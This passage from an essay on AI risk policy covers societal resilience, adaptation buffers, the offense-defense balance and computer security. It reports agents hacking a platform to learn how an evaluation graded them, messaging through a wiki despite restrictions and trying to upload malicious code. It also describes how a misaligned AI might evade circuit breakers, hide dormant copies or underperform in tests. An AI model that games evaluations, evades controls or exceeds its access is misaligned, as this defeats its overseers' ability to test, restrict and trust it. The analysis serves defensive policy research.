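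The balance among AIs is the most directly relevant to misalignment, because other AIs could respond to a takeover attempt as fast as the attacker acts. An AI that guards a power grid or checks orders at a DNA laboratory could refuse a misaligned system's request and alert people within seconds. This protection depends on whether the guards are capable enough, whether some are aligned, and whether they would refuse to join the attacker. A balance among states or companies does not guarantee any of these conditions.

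Spreading AI among many owners doesn't necessarily produce many different AIs. If ten thousand companies rent the same model, they share its power, but any hidden flaw in its aims is present in every copy. Naam is right to count the people who have access when the concern is tyranny, but protection against misaligned AI depends on how many models developers have trained separately, and differently enough that they don't share the same flaws.

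## Making society resilient

If the AIs that guard a power grid share an attacker's flaws, the attack may get through, and the damage then depends on the grid and the people who run it. Some researchers think safety work should concentrate on the places an AI would have to exploit to do serious harm, such as email systems, laboratories, hospitals and power stations. They call defenses in these places *downstream*, because they take effect after someone has built and deployed an AI. Downstream defenses suit a decentralized strategy, since a hospital can protect itself without anyone deciding who may build AI.

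### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) distinguishes efforts to control which AI capabilities exist, and who gets them, from *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Climate policy has the same distinction between cutting emissions to limit warming and building sea walls to limit the damage.

They expect control to become harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards inside a model also fail, because small teams that hold the model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about viruses also hinders students and scientists as well as terrorists.

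Harm from AI follows a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation works on the last three links. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI for *spear phishing*, sending deceptive messages tailored to individual employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to obtain its secret documents and sell them to a foreign state.

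To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and governments can make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal. If the emails go out anyway, the company can defend itself with staff training and software that flags suspicious messages. It can also let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in, remedies can limit the damage. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones, and the government could discourage engineers from working for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten knowledge to build the weapon.

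All these measures work equally well whether an AI or a person wrote the emails. But remedies only work if there is time between the initial harm and its worst effects, and someone is left to act. Stolen blueprints leave years to respond, while a pathogen that spreads silently may leave almost no time.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same steps to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand AI more and more decisions because it seems cheaper or better. Governments could keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it had proved trustworthy, as they do with new drugs. They could also require human approval of important decisions and protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI systems from decision-making roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. This assumes the agencies do not themselves depend on the AI.

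### The adaptation buffer

At first, usually only one or a few companies have a new AI capability. The *adaptation buffer* is the time before the capability becomes cheap and widespread, when defenders can prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner recommends making the most of these buffers, as this is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread.

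The length of the buffer depends on how the capability spreads. At the illustrative rate used earlier, training a given system becomes a hundred times cheaper in a little over four years. But people can download open-weight models instead of training their own, so if those models are three months behind the best, as Naam estimated, the buffer lasts three months. Theft could end it sooner. Three months may be enough to repair some software, but a country could not refit its schools with air filters or replace its grid equipment in that time.

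Defenders also lose whatever part of the buffer passes in secret. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that protection depends on the time between companies disclosing a capability to governments and malicious actors obtaining it. A company that uses a new system internally for six months before telling anyone may use up the whole buffer. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend releasing models in stages and giving defenders access to frontier systems while everyone else has weaker ones.

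The buffer protects people from those who get a capability late, but not from the frontier system itself, which has its abilities from the first day, possibly before its developers know about them. If that system is misaligned, people must rely on defenses they built earlier, against weaker systems. Buffers therefore work better against criminals and terrorists than against a takeover attempt that starts inside a laboratory.

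### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for putting resilience first. By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity, which took decades to transform the world. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have similar time to adjust to AI, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

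Some argue that a model cannot be the main defense against misuse because it lacks context. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a criminal, so its safeguards will either block legitimate work or let attackers through. Spam filters and secure browsers work better because they act where the attack arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to misaligned AI, since hardened infrastructure also resists an AI that attacks without being told to. They also expect companies to reject badly behaved systems before those systems become powerful. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system might fake good behavior to avoid rejection, but Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can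 examine a system's internal workings.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes that policymakers can set such risks aside and that control is enough without alignment. The asteroid comparison supports waiting less than it may seem to, because astronomers could measure YR4 without making a collision more likely, while finding out whether a very capable AI would seize power may require building one.

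Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also worry that falling training costs would make enforcement harsher. If many applications ran on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, as when computer worms spread through the world's Windows machines in the 2000s. A policy that depends on keeping models scarce also leaves people unprepared if someone leaks one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable only because enriched uranium is scarce. Advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for training the most capable systems, so this objection is strongest for abilities that models have had for a few years.

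Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their recommendations could backfire. They describe early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government as "no regret" policies, useful whatever AI turns out to be. Open model releases and competition among regulators would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue these policies, cautiously, while preparing to change course.

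### The incidents of summer 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject on September 14, 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through an old wiki despite restrictions, and still others had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it.

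The AI safety community largely saw the Hugging Face break-in as an alignment crisis that would deepen as agents learned to reason covertly. Security professionals largely blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions and did not think AI had reached a new level of hacking skill. Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security professionals, and write that known methods of *AI control* would have prevented the break-in. AI control means monitoring and restricting a system, for instance by isolating it or limiting its permissions, so that it can do little harm even if its aims are bad. They do not think old security practices will be enough, because control will have to improve as agents do.

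They expect additional money to do more good in control than in alignment. They want to spend it on researching better methods, turning existing research into usable tools, and changing companies so that staff use those tools. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they think standards for how companies govern themselves should be a key way to pace frontier AI development.

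They disagree with the AI safety community's assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would identify the harms it could do and defend against each one. Hacking is urgent because agents can do it on their own, and advances in AI may tip the balance toward attackers. They call for similar investment against biological risks and risks from military AI, a subject their 2025 essay left out.

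Kapoor and Narayanan also say they gave too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

These admissions weaken the 2025 argument more than the two of them suggest. That argument relied on a system having to behave well in minor decisions before it was trusted with important ones. OpenAI's agents reached the internet while the company was still testing them, so future customers could not have stopped them by being cautious.

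Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis" that AI's abilities and harms grow gradually enough for society to react. The agents' misbehavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public response was fierce. This is evidence that society will get warning of misbehavior by clumsy systems, but it is weaker evidence about skillful ones, because outsiders learn of an incident only when someone finds its traces.

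### How good is the evidence?

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by function. Their examples for two kinds of attack include:

| Function | AI-enabled cyberattack | AI-enabled biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist: make a shock less likely or less severe | Extra proof of identity at login | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Absorb: keep vital services going during it | Isolating infected systems while backups run | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine |
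| Recover: restore normal life | Rebuilding from offline copies | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics |
| Adapt: be less vulnerable next time | Incident reporting, rewards for better security | Stronger international biosecurity rules |

They find little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI. The examples in the table come from dangers that did not involve AI. Studies of disasters, climate and health suggest that this kind of preparation reduces damage. Plans for responding to hacking are fairly mature, but software for detecting AI-generated content is not. Nobody knows which AI risks are most likely, which makes it hard to choose among the measures. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) attempts to measure a society's resilience in advance by identifying the capacities that are supposed to produce it.

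One weak system can also limit the benefit of making others resilient. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights kept running late because damaged roads and railways stopped airline staff from getting to work.

### Against an adversary that plans

Unlike a storm, a misaligned AI might look for the weakest point in a system's defenses. Suppose a water company has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, an accident gets past all three once in a thousand times. But an attacker could get past all three by tricking one engineer whose password opens them all, and the one-in-a-thousand figure doesn't measure how likely that is.

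*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on this difference. Some losses of control are accidental, as when many AI systems compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the systems can end these immediately, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. Others involve an adversarial AI that works against the response. It might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and restart when the network came back, so responders would have to remove the threat before reconnecting anything. It might also learn what triggers a circuit breaker and stay below that level, or trip the breaker on purpose to cause a blackout.

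The most robust measures work even if no one recognizes the attacker or guesses its plan. Gruetzemacher proposes defenses that rely on physical and mathematical limits even a superintelligence could not get around. Examples include hardware that lets autonomous machines act only with cryptographic authorization, and hand-operated emergency shutoffs for power plants. Gruetzemacher draws on work by RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who aim to leave a superintelligent AI only methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people.

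Manual fallback is a good example of resilience. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by switching the equipment back on by hand. This worked regardless of the hackers' goals or the sophistication of their software. But people lose skills they never use, and a utility that lets AI run everything may soon have nobody who can operate the equipment manually. *Military AI Cyber Agents* proposes something similar, which its abstract calls "analogue resilience", as one of three protections against autonomous cyberweapons.

 

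Separated networks help in a similar way. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had to reach computers with no internet connection, and someone probably carried it in on a USB drive. The attack succeeded, but separation forced the attackers to depend on a person, which gives defenders another chance to notice. Offline backups let a hospital rebuild its records after any attack. But a patient intruder could corrupt the records for months before striking, so the hospital needs old copies as well as recent ones, and has to practice restoring them.

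Local supplies of food, medicine and power help people through both an attack and the response to it. Gruetzemacher warns that stopping a dangerous AI might mean shutting down networks or even power grids, which would do terrible harm. Suppose a shutdown would certainly work and would do a tenth as much harm as the AI. Officials should then order one only if they think there is more than a 10 percent chance that the threat is real. If good reserves cut the harm from a shutdown to a hundredth of the harm from the AI, a 1 percent chance would be enough. Officials who act on such slight evidence will mostly be responding to false alarms, so the reserves would have to last through several shutdowns.

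Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter an AI that is deciding whether to attack. If resilience cut an attacker's possible gain from 10 to 1, against a possible loss of 1, defenders would need to catch half of all attempts instead of 91 percent, according to the formula for the attacker's dilemma.

These measures protect services better than they protect lives. Hand-operated pumps are no use if a plague has killed the people who work them. The measures also fail if people trust a misaligned AI to schedule the drills and manage the backups. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy paper that considers scattered, self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI in case all prevention fails.

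### Who pays

Suppose manual controls would cost a water company $10 million, save it $4 million in expected losses and save its customers $30 million. Society would gain $24 million, but the company would lose $6 million, so it has no commercial reason to install them. Nielsen raised the same problem with d/acc, and Bengio and colleagues find it in resilience generally. AI developers, too, bear only part of the risks they create.

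Known spending on resilience is small. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants totaling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it will fund. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and the companies behind Stargate, a data center project, have pledged $500 billion over four years. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares American strategy to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

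Governments can pay for protection directly, offer tax credits, or promise to buy defensive products that do not exist yet. Liability, which Kapoor and Narayanan favor, would make AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause, and would give their insurers a reason to demand precautions. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to compensate. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and after an AI takeover there might be no courts to hear a lawsuit.

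Regulation can work even if no one is able to pay for the damage afterwards. Many countries already require hospitals to keep emergency generators, whatever might cause a power cut. Governments could similarly require manual controls at waterworks and offline records at banks, and ordinary safety inspectors could enforce these rules.

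## What the offense-defense balance is and how it scales

A water company deciding how much to spend on manual controls needs to know how much safety the money buys, which may change once attackers also have more to spend. Scholars of war have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly as it applies to armies and territory.

Jervis included both the cost of offsetting an opponent's weapons and the advantage of striking first in the offense-defense balance. Most later scholars use the term only for the cost and treat first-strike advantage separately.

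In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were replying to critics who said that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. If an invader needs $3 million worth of forces to overcome $1 million worth of defenses, the balance is 3. Defending is cheaper when the balance is above 1, and attacking is cheaper when it is below 1.

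*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. Even if $3 million of offense overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million may not overcome $2 million. For example, invaders can walk around half a border wall, so a complete wall is far more than twice as useful. Partly because of cost, France's Maginot Line fortifications covered only part of its eastern border, and Germany avoided them in 1940. If both countries had had twice as much to spend, France might have closed the gap.

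Garfinkel and Dafoe's definition allows for such changes. Let *F*(*A*, *D*) be the success that an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. Success might mean the area captured, the number of computers disabled or the probability of winning. Choose a level of success, and let *a* be the smallest investment that achieves it against *D*. The balance is then

*a* / *D*

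and it can be different for every value of *D*. (Garfinkel and Dafoe turn the fraction over, so that a larger number means an easier attack.) The same function also shows how well an attacker does at a fixed ratio, for instance when both sides invest equally.

### Ten crossings and a hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their model of an invasion with a border that has ten possible points of attack, where the defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose. Suppose at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. The defender does best by spreading its army evenly, and the attacker does best by sending a full 1,000 soldiers to as many points as it can.

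If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the defender has 100 at each of ten points. The attacker sends everyone to one point and loses 200, and 800 get through. If each side has 2,000, the attacker fills two points and 1,200 get through, so growth on both sides helps the attacker at first. But with 4,000 on each side only 800 get through, and with 5,000 nobody does, because the 500 defenders at each point can destroy the 1,000 attackers that fit there.

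Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for "offensive-then-defensive". As both sides' forces grow, the additional soldiers at first help the attacker, who can concentrate them where the defender is thin. Eventually the defender is strong everywhere, and the attacker has no room to bring in more soldiers. In 1944 the Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to guard many beaches. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany could have guarded every plausible beach more easily, while with much smaller forces the Allies might not have landed enough soldiers to achieve anything.

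Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. In their model, a system has *N* flaws, and each side finds a random selection of them, averaging one flaw per unit of effort. Until one side has found every flaw, an attacker who invests *A* units against a defender who invests *D* units can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* zero-days. With 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days if each side invests 10 units, 25 if each invests 50, 9 again if each invests 90, and none if each invests 100.

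The cost ratio changes just as much. If the defender has invested 1 unit, the attacker needs to invest about 1 unit to expect one zero-day, so the balance is about 1. If the defender has invested 50 units, the attacker needs only 2, and the balance is 0.04. If the defender has invested 99 units, the attacker needs 100, and the balance is about 1 again.

These averages don't show how likely the attacker is to win when a single flaw is enough. An invented example, which is not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's article, does. A system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker wins if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. For any particular flaw this happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the attacker's chance of winning is

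1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The attacker's chance of success stays above 99 percent for every *p* between about 5 and 95 percent. If the defender went from finding half the flaws to finding 90 percent, and the attacker improved equally, the defender would have fixed 40 more flaws and still be almost certain to lose. Judged by the number of successful attacks, the defender's work would seem to have achieved nothing until it was nearly complete.

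### What the curve depends on

The example assumes that both sides search equally well. A defender who finds 90 percent of the flaws still loses 63 percent of the time to an attacker who finds 10 percent. If the attacker finds every flaw, the defender has to find 99.9 percent of them to keep the attacker's chance of winning to 10 percent.

Many defenders hardly search for flaws in their own systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes organizations that spend little on computer security, in some cases because they calculate that attackers won't bother with them. AI makes attacks cheaper, so more of these organizations become worth attacking. If such a defender still finds 1 percent of its flaws while the attacker goes from finding 1 percent to finding 10 percent, the attacker's chance of success rises from 63 percent to almost 100 percent. Greater investment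 by both sides eventually favors defense, but these organizations may not invest until an attack has badly hurt them.

The example also assumes that the number of flaws is fixed. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and even repairs can introduce new ones. Suppose a system gains 20 flaws every month, and at the end of each month the defender finds and repairs the same share of all the flaws present. If the share is half, about 20 flaws typically remain. If it is 90 percent, about 2 remain, and if it is 99 percent, about 0.2. Defenders can therefore keep the number of flaws low, even as new ones keep appearing, if they find and repair them quickly enough. But if AI also leads developers to write ten times as much code, with as many flaws per line, ten times as many flaws remain for any given share repaired.

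In the example, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws. They think this is more likely when both use highly optimized tools than when people search in their own ways. If the correlation between the two searches is 0.9, the attacker's chance at *p* = 1 percent falls from 63 to about 9 percent, and at *p* = 50 percent it falls from almost 100 to 92 percent. Such overlap helps against criminals who use the same commercial AI as everyone else, but much less against a misaligned AI that is more capable than any defender's, because that AI would find flaws that the defenders' tools can't.

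The attacker in the example needs only one flaw, but some attacks use several. The Stuxnet worm used four zero-days. If the attacker needs any four of the flaws, its chance of success falls from 63 percent to about 2 percent when *p* is 1 or 99 percent, although it still wins almost every time when *p* is 50 percent. Systems that stay safe after one failure therefore shorten the period in which attackers have the advantage. Larger systems lengthen that period, because if there are 1,000 flaws and one is enough, the attacker's chance is still 63 percent when both sides find 99.9 percent of them.

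### When more spending never helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for OD-scaling: full coverage of a point stops an attack there, enough spending covers every point, lower spending leaves a gap somewhere, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition that a defender who spends enough can cover every point. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, the ship can expect one missile in an attack of ten to get through, and ten in an attack of a hundred. Firing many more interceptors wouldn't solve this, because they would get in each other's way. Drones might eventually do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

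They leave attacks with pathogens to later research. The condition suggests that the result depends on the kind of defense. An attacker could design an enormous number of pathogens, so a defender who needs a separate vaccine for each one could never cover them all. A defender who relies on clean air instead has to protect a large but finite number of buildings.

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways in which technology can change the offense-defense balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did, change how well each side's forces work, as machine guns did, or let both sides commit far more resources to the same conflict. They think AI will make this last effect much more important, because programs are easy to copy. In War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, they predicted that as this effect grows in cyberattacks, defenders would eventually find every flaw that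 anyone could discover, leaving attackers nothing to exploit.

However, the transition to that result matters as much as the result. If AI moves both sides from the top of the table to the bottom over several years, attackers win nearly every contest in between, and one of those contests could be a takeover attempt. A decentralized strategy must therefore get defenders through the middle of the table quickly, or before misaligned systems have the same abilities. The adaptation buffer Toner recommends would help if defenders got access early enough to search first.

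### Four domains and ten steps

The calculation with 100 flaws covers a single system. An AI attempting a takeover could choose among several domains, such as computer networks, biology, weapons and persuasion. If defenders have to hold four domains and have an independent 90 percent chance of holding each, their chance of holding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and each additional domain lowers it further.

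Under the attacker's dilemma, each extra step gives defenders another chance to detect the attack. If an operation has ten steps and defenders have an independent 20 percent chance of noticing each one, the attacker goes undetected about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

These two calculations can describe the same conflict. If an attack in any of the four domains takes ten such steps and defenders can stop whatever they notice, they have an 89 percent chance of holding each domain and a 63 percent chance of holding all four. Doubling their chance of noticing each step, from 20 to 40 percent, cuts the attacker's chance in each domain to 0.6 percent and raises the defenders' chance of holding all four to 98 percent. But suppose detection stays at 20 percent and one domain needs only two steps, while the other three still need ten. The attacker then succeeds in that domain 64 percent of the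 time, and the defenders' chance of holding all four falls to about 26 percent.

These figures assume that the attacker tries each domain once and that its failures are independent. If defenders shut it down after its first failure, they win about 89 percent of the time against a ten-step attack. If nobody can trace the failures, it can keep trying, and twenty attempts with an 11 percent chance each give it roughly a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Tracing failed attacks and stopping the attacker from trying again may therefore matter more than blocking a few additional attempts.

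### Can strong domains make up for weak ones?

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that one offense-dominant domain is not a failure in itself, because defense-dominant domains can compensate for it. He gave the example of cannon, which made castles useless, but thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attack more now than it did a thousand years ago.

A listener objected that good computer security does not protect against a plague, and that nuclear weapons make physical warfare strongly offense-dominant. Otto and SammyDMartin's single domain theorem supports this objection.

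Strong defense in one domain can make up for weak defense in another when an attack has to get through both. For example, a misaligned AI in a data center can't physically make a pathogen, so it would have to hack an automated laboratory, or pay or persuade someone to make it. Suppose that nothing can stop the pathogen after its release, but that good security and alert people leave the AI only a 10 percent chance of getting it made. The risk from this attack is then 10 percent, even though defense fails completely in biology.

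A terrorist with laboratory training could skip those steps, so the same well-defended domains would give much less protection. They would also stop protecting people from the AI once it controlled its own robots and laboratories. Buterin's claim is therefore most convincing for an AI that still depends on people and their machines. His opponents are right about attacks that need nothing from the well-defended domains, such as nuclear attacks, which the world has relied on deterrence to prevent.

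### One balance or many

In *d/acc*, Buterin writes of "the offense/defense balance", although he treats the domains of defense separately. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer "an" offense-defense balance, since each one applies to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. For example, when historians discuss the balance in Europe, they usually mean the one that applies to European states trying to capture territory. The same software can be hard for one attacker to attack and easy for another, and the result also depends on whether the defender is a large technology company with its own security researchers or a small utility with none.

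Some critics of defensive acceleration go further and argue that improving one balance can make another worse. One critic imagines a country, Lowland, that must spend $3 on invading mountainous Highland for every $1 Highland spends on defense. Conquering all of Highland might be relatively cheaper than conquering half if Highland has too few people to defend its whole territory, so the balance depends on what the attacker wants.

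The balance also depends on who attacks. Suppose Lowland needs $3 of attack to overcome each $1 of Highland's defenses, but Highland needs only $1 of attack to overcome $6 of Lowland's. Multiplying the two attack-to-defense ratios gives a *compound balance* of 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Because this is below 1, both countries do better by preparing to attack. Lowland needs $6 to defend against each dollar of Highland's attack, but only $3 to overcome each dollar of Highland's defense. Highland's mountains protect it well, but it also has a reason to attack because its advantage in attack is even larger than its advantage in defense.

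Lowland could change this by building strong fortifications. If Highland then needed $6 to overcome $6 of Lowland's defenses, the compound balance would rise to 3 and both countries would do better to defend. But a third country might have a contagious biological weapon that it had never used against Lowland for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. Fortifications that sealed the border would remove that fear and make an attack by the third country more likely, even though they were purely defensive.

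People confronting a misaligned AI also face two balances. One compares the resources the AI needs to get into their systems with the resources they need to keep it out. The other compares the resources they need to find and destroy the AI with those it needs to hide and copy itself. Strong defenses on their own systems do not help them shut down an AI that is growing in secret. If the AI becomes much harder to destroy each month, they may do better to act early than to keep adding protection, even if their protection is good.

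Even a shift toward defense may do harm if it stops partway. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because it takes few weapons to keep the peace. They do less well when attack has a large advantage, because war is likely, though it tends to be short, with small losses. They do worst in between, because they have to arm heavily and any war that breaks out is large.

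Moving from strong offense to a moderate position could therefore leave states worse off. This is a serious caution for rival governments, but it depends on wars under strong offense being small and inexpensive. A misaligned AI seeking lasting control, or a group releasing a deadly pathogen, would not fight that kind of war. Against such attackers, a modest improvement in defense is worth having even if it leads to more spending.

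### What to measure

Records of past violence are a poor measure of the balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, an essay by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, cites the lack of a long-run trend in the rate of deaths in conflict as reassurance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths could be low because defending is easy, because defenders are spending heavily, or because nobody wants to attack.

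*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* explains why the number of attacks can also mislead. In the nineteenth century, guns were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close to the president. Modern rifles are cheap and accurate from half a kilometer away, which greatly helps attackers, but assassinations need not become more common because the Secret Service can adapt. The rate of assassinations may stay the same while protecting a president costs far more and keeps the president further from the public.

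A useful measurement would name the attacker, the target, the goal, the defender and the date, and then estimate costs. Suppose testers find that five skilled people with a current AI model would need $2 million for an even chance of cutting off a city's power for a week. After the utility spends $1 million on manual controls, the group would need $8 million, so each dollar of defense has added $6 to the cost of the attack. If a new model later brought that cost down to $3 million, the utility would know how much protection it had lost.

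Because the balance changes with scale, testers would need to estimate it at several levels of spending. Measuring only at low spending could lead them to conclude that AI will always favor attackers, and measuring only at high spending could lead them to the opposite conclusion. They would also have to look for the easiest target that would still give the attacker what it wants, since the average cost of attacking a hundred utilities is misleading if one that supplies the others is cheap to attack.

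Money is a poor measure of how hard an attack would be for a misaligned AI, which might steal what it needs. More informative measures would be how much computing power the AI could take without anyone noticing, how many people it would have to deceive, and how many alarms it would set off. Testers could measure these by asking an AI to attack a copy of a real network. But a misaligned AI might deliberately perform badly, making the defenses look stronger than they are.

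## Evidence from computer security

Computer security has better records of attack and defense than any other domain in this debate. Researchers list newly found flaws in a public catalogue, companies announce repairs, and security firms track which flaws intruders use. These records don't include the cost of an attack, but together they can be used for a first test of whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

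### If developers found every flaw first

Buterin expects developers to catch flaws before release, which assumes that their flaw-finding AI is as good as the attackers'. He accepts in *My response to AI 2027* that attackers would find many flaws if they alone had a superintelligent flaw-finder. If developers have one too, they can run it automatically on each new version of a program. This would lead to the extreme case in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, where attackers run out of flaws. As evidence, Buterin cites a decline in errors per thousand lines of carefully made code, though an AI research tool compiled the data. He says he is more optimistic than most leading security experts.

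Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, think attackers have long had the advantage and that AI might make it overwhelming. But they also speculate that flaws could eventually be found and repaired continuously as people write software. Later, an organization's own AI agents might repair software it had bought, without waiting for the seller. Someone would then have to decide whether the repair was correct and who was liable if it broke something.

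Even a very good search can miss a flaw. *Formal verification* aims to prove that a program has no flaws of a particular kind. Suppose a bank wants to be sure that its program never lets a customer withdraw more than the balance. A tester might try a million withdrawals and find no problem, but the next one could still fail. To verify the program, developers write a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must always do. A person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every possible withdrawal, and a small program called a proof checker examines each step. The checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so developers can use proofs from an AI they do not trust.

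Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for most programs. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. At that rate, a system of 50 million lines would need more than 100,000 person-years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce that work.

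A proof that a program is correct covers only the properties in its specification. If a bank forgot to specify that customers may not see one another's balances, a verified program might still reveal them. The proof also assumes that the computer chip works as its makers describe. Buterin accepts that some flaws will remain because people find it hard to state exactly what they want, and he expects developers of unimportant software to use AI to add features instead of removing every error. But he thinks neither exception applies to systems that keep people alive, and he wants makers of critical hardware to design it so that others can verify it.

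He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the people who fear it suppose. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to solve every problem except defending against attackers. It is weaker evidence of how quickly people would replace their existing code. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something even older.

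### The flood of flaws in 2026

Publicly catalogued security flaws are known as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. The news site Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models.

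Most of these flaws probably existed before anyone found them, so a higher count doesn't mean that software has become worse. The count may not be a good measure of progress either. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, points out that some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so the number fixed in an update is a poor guide to the remaining risk. To avoid unreliable submissions, the research group Epoch AI counts only flaws reported by 21 well-known organizations. It thinks the increase is almost certainly due in part, but not necessarily entirely, to flaws becoming easier to find.

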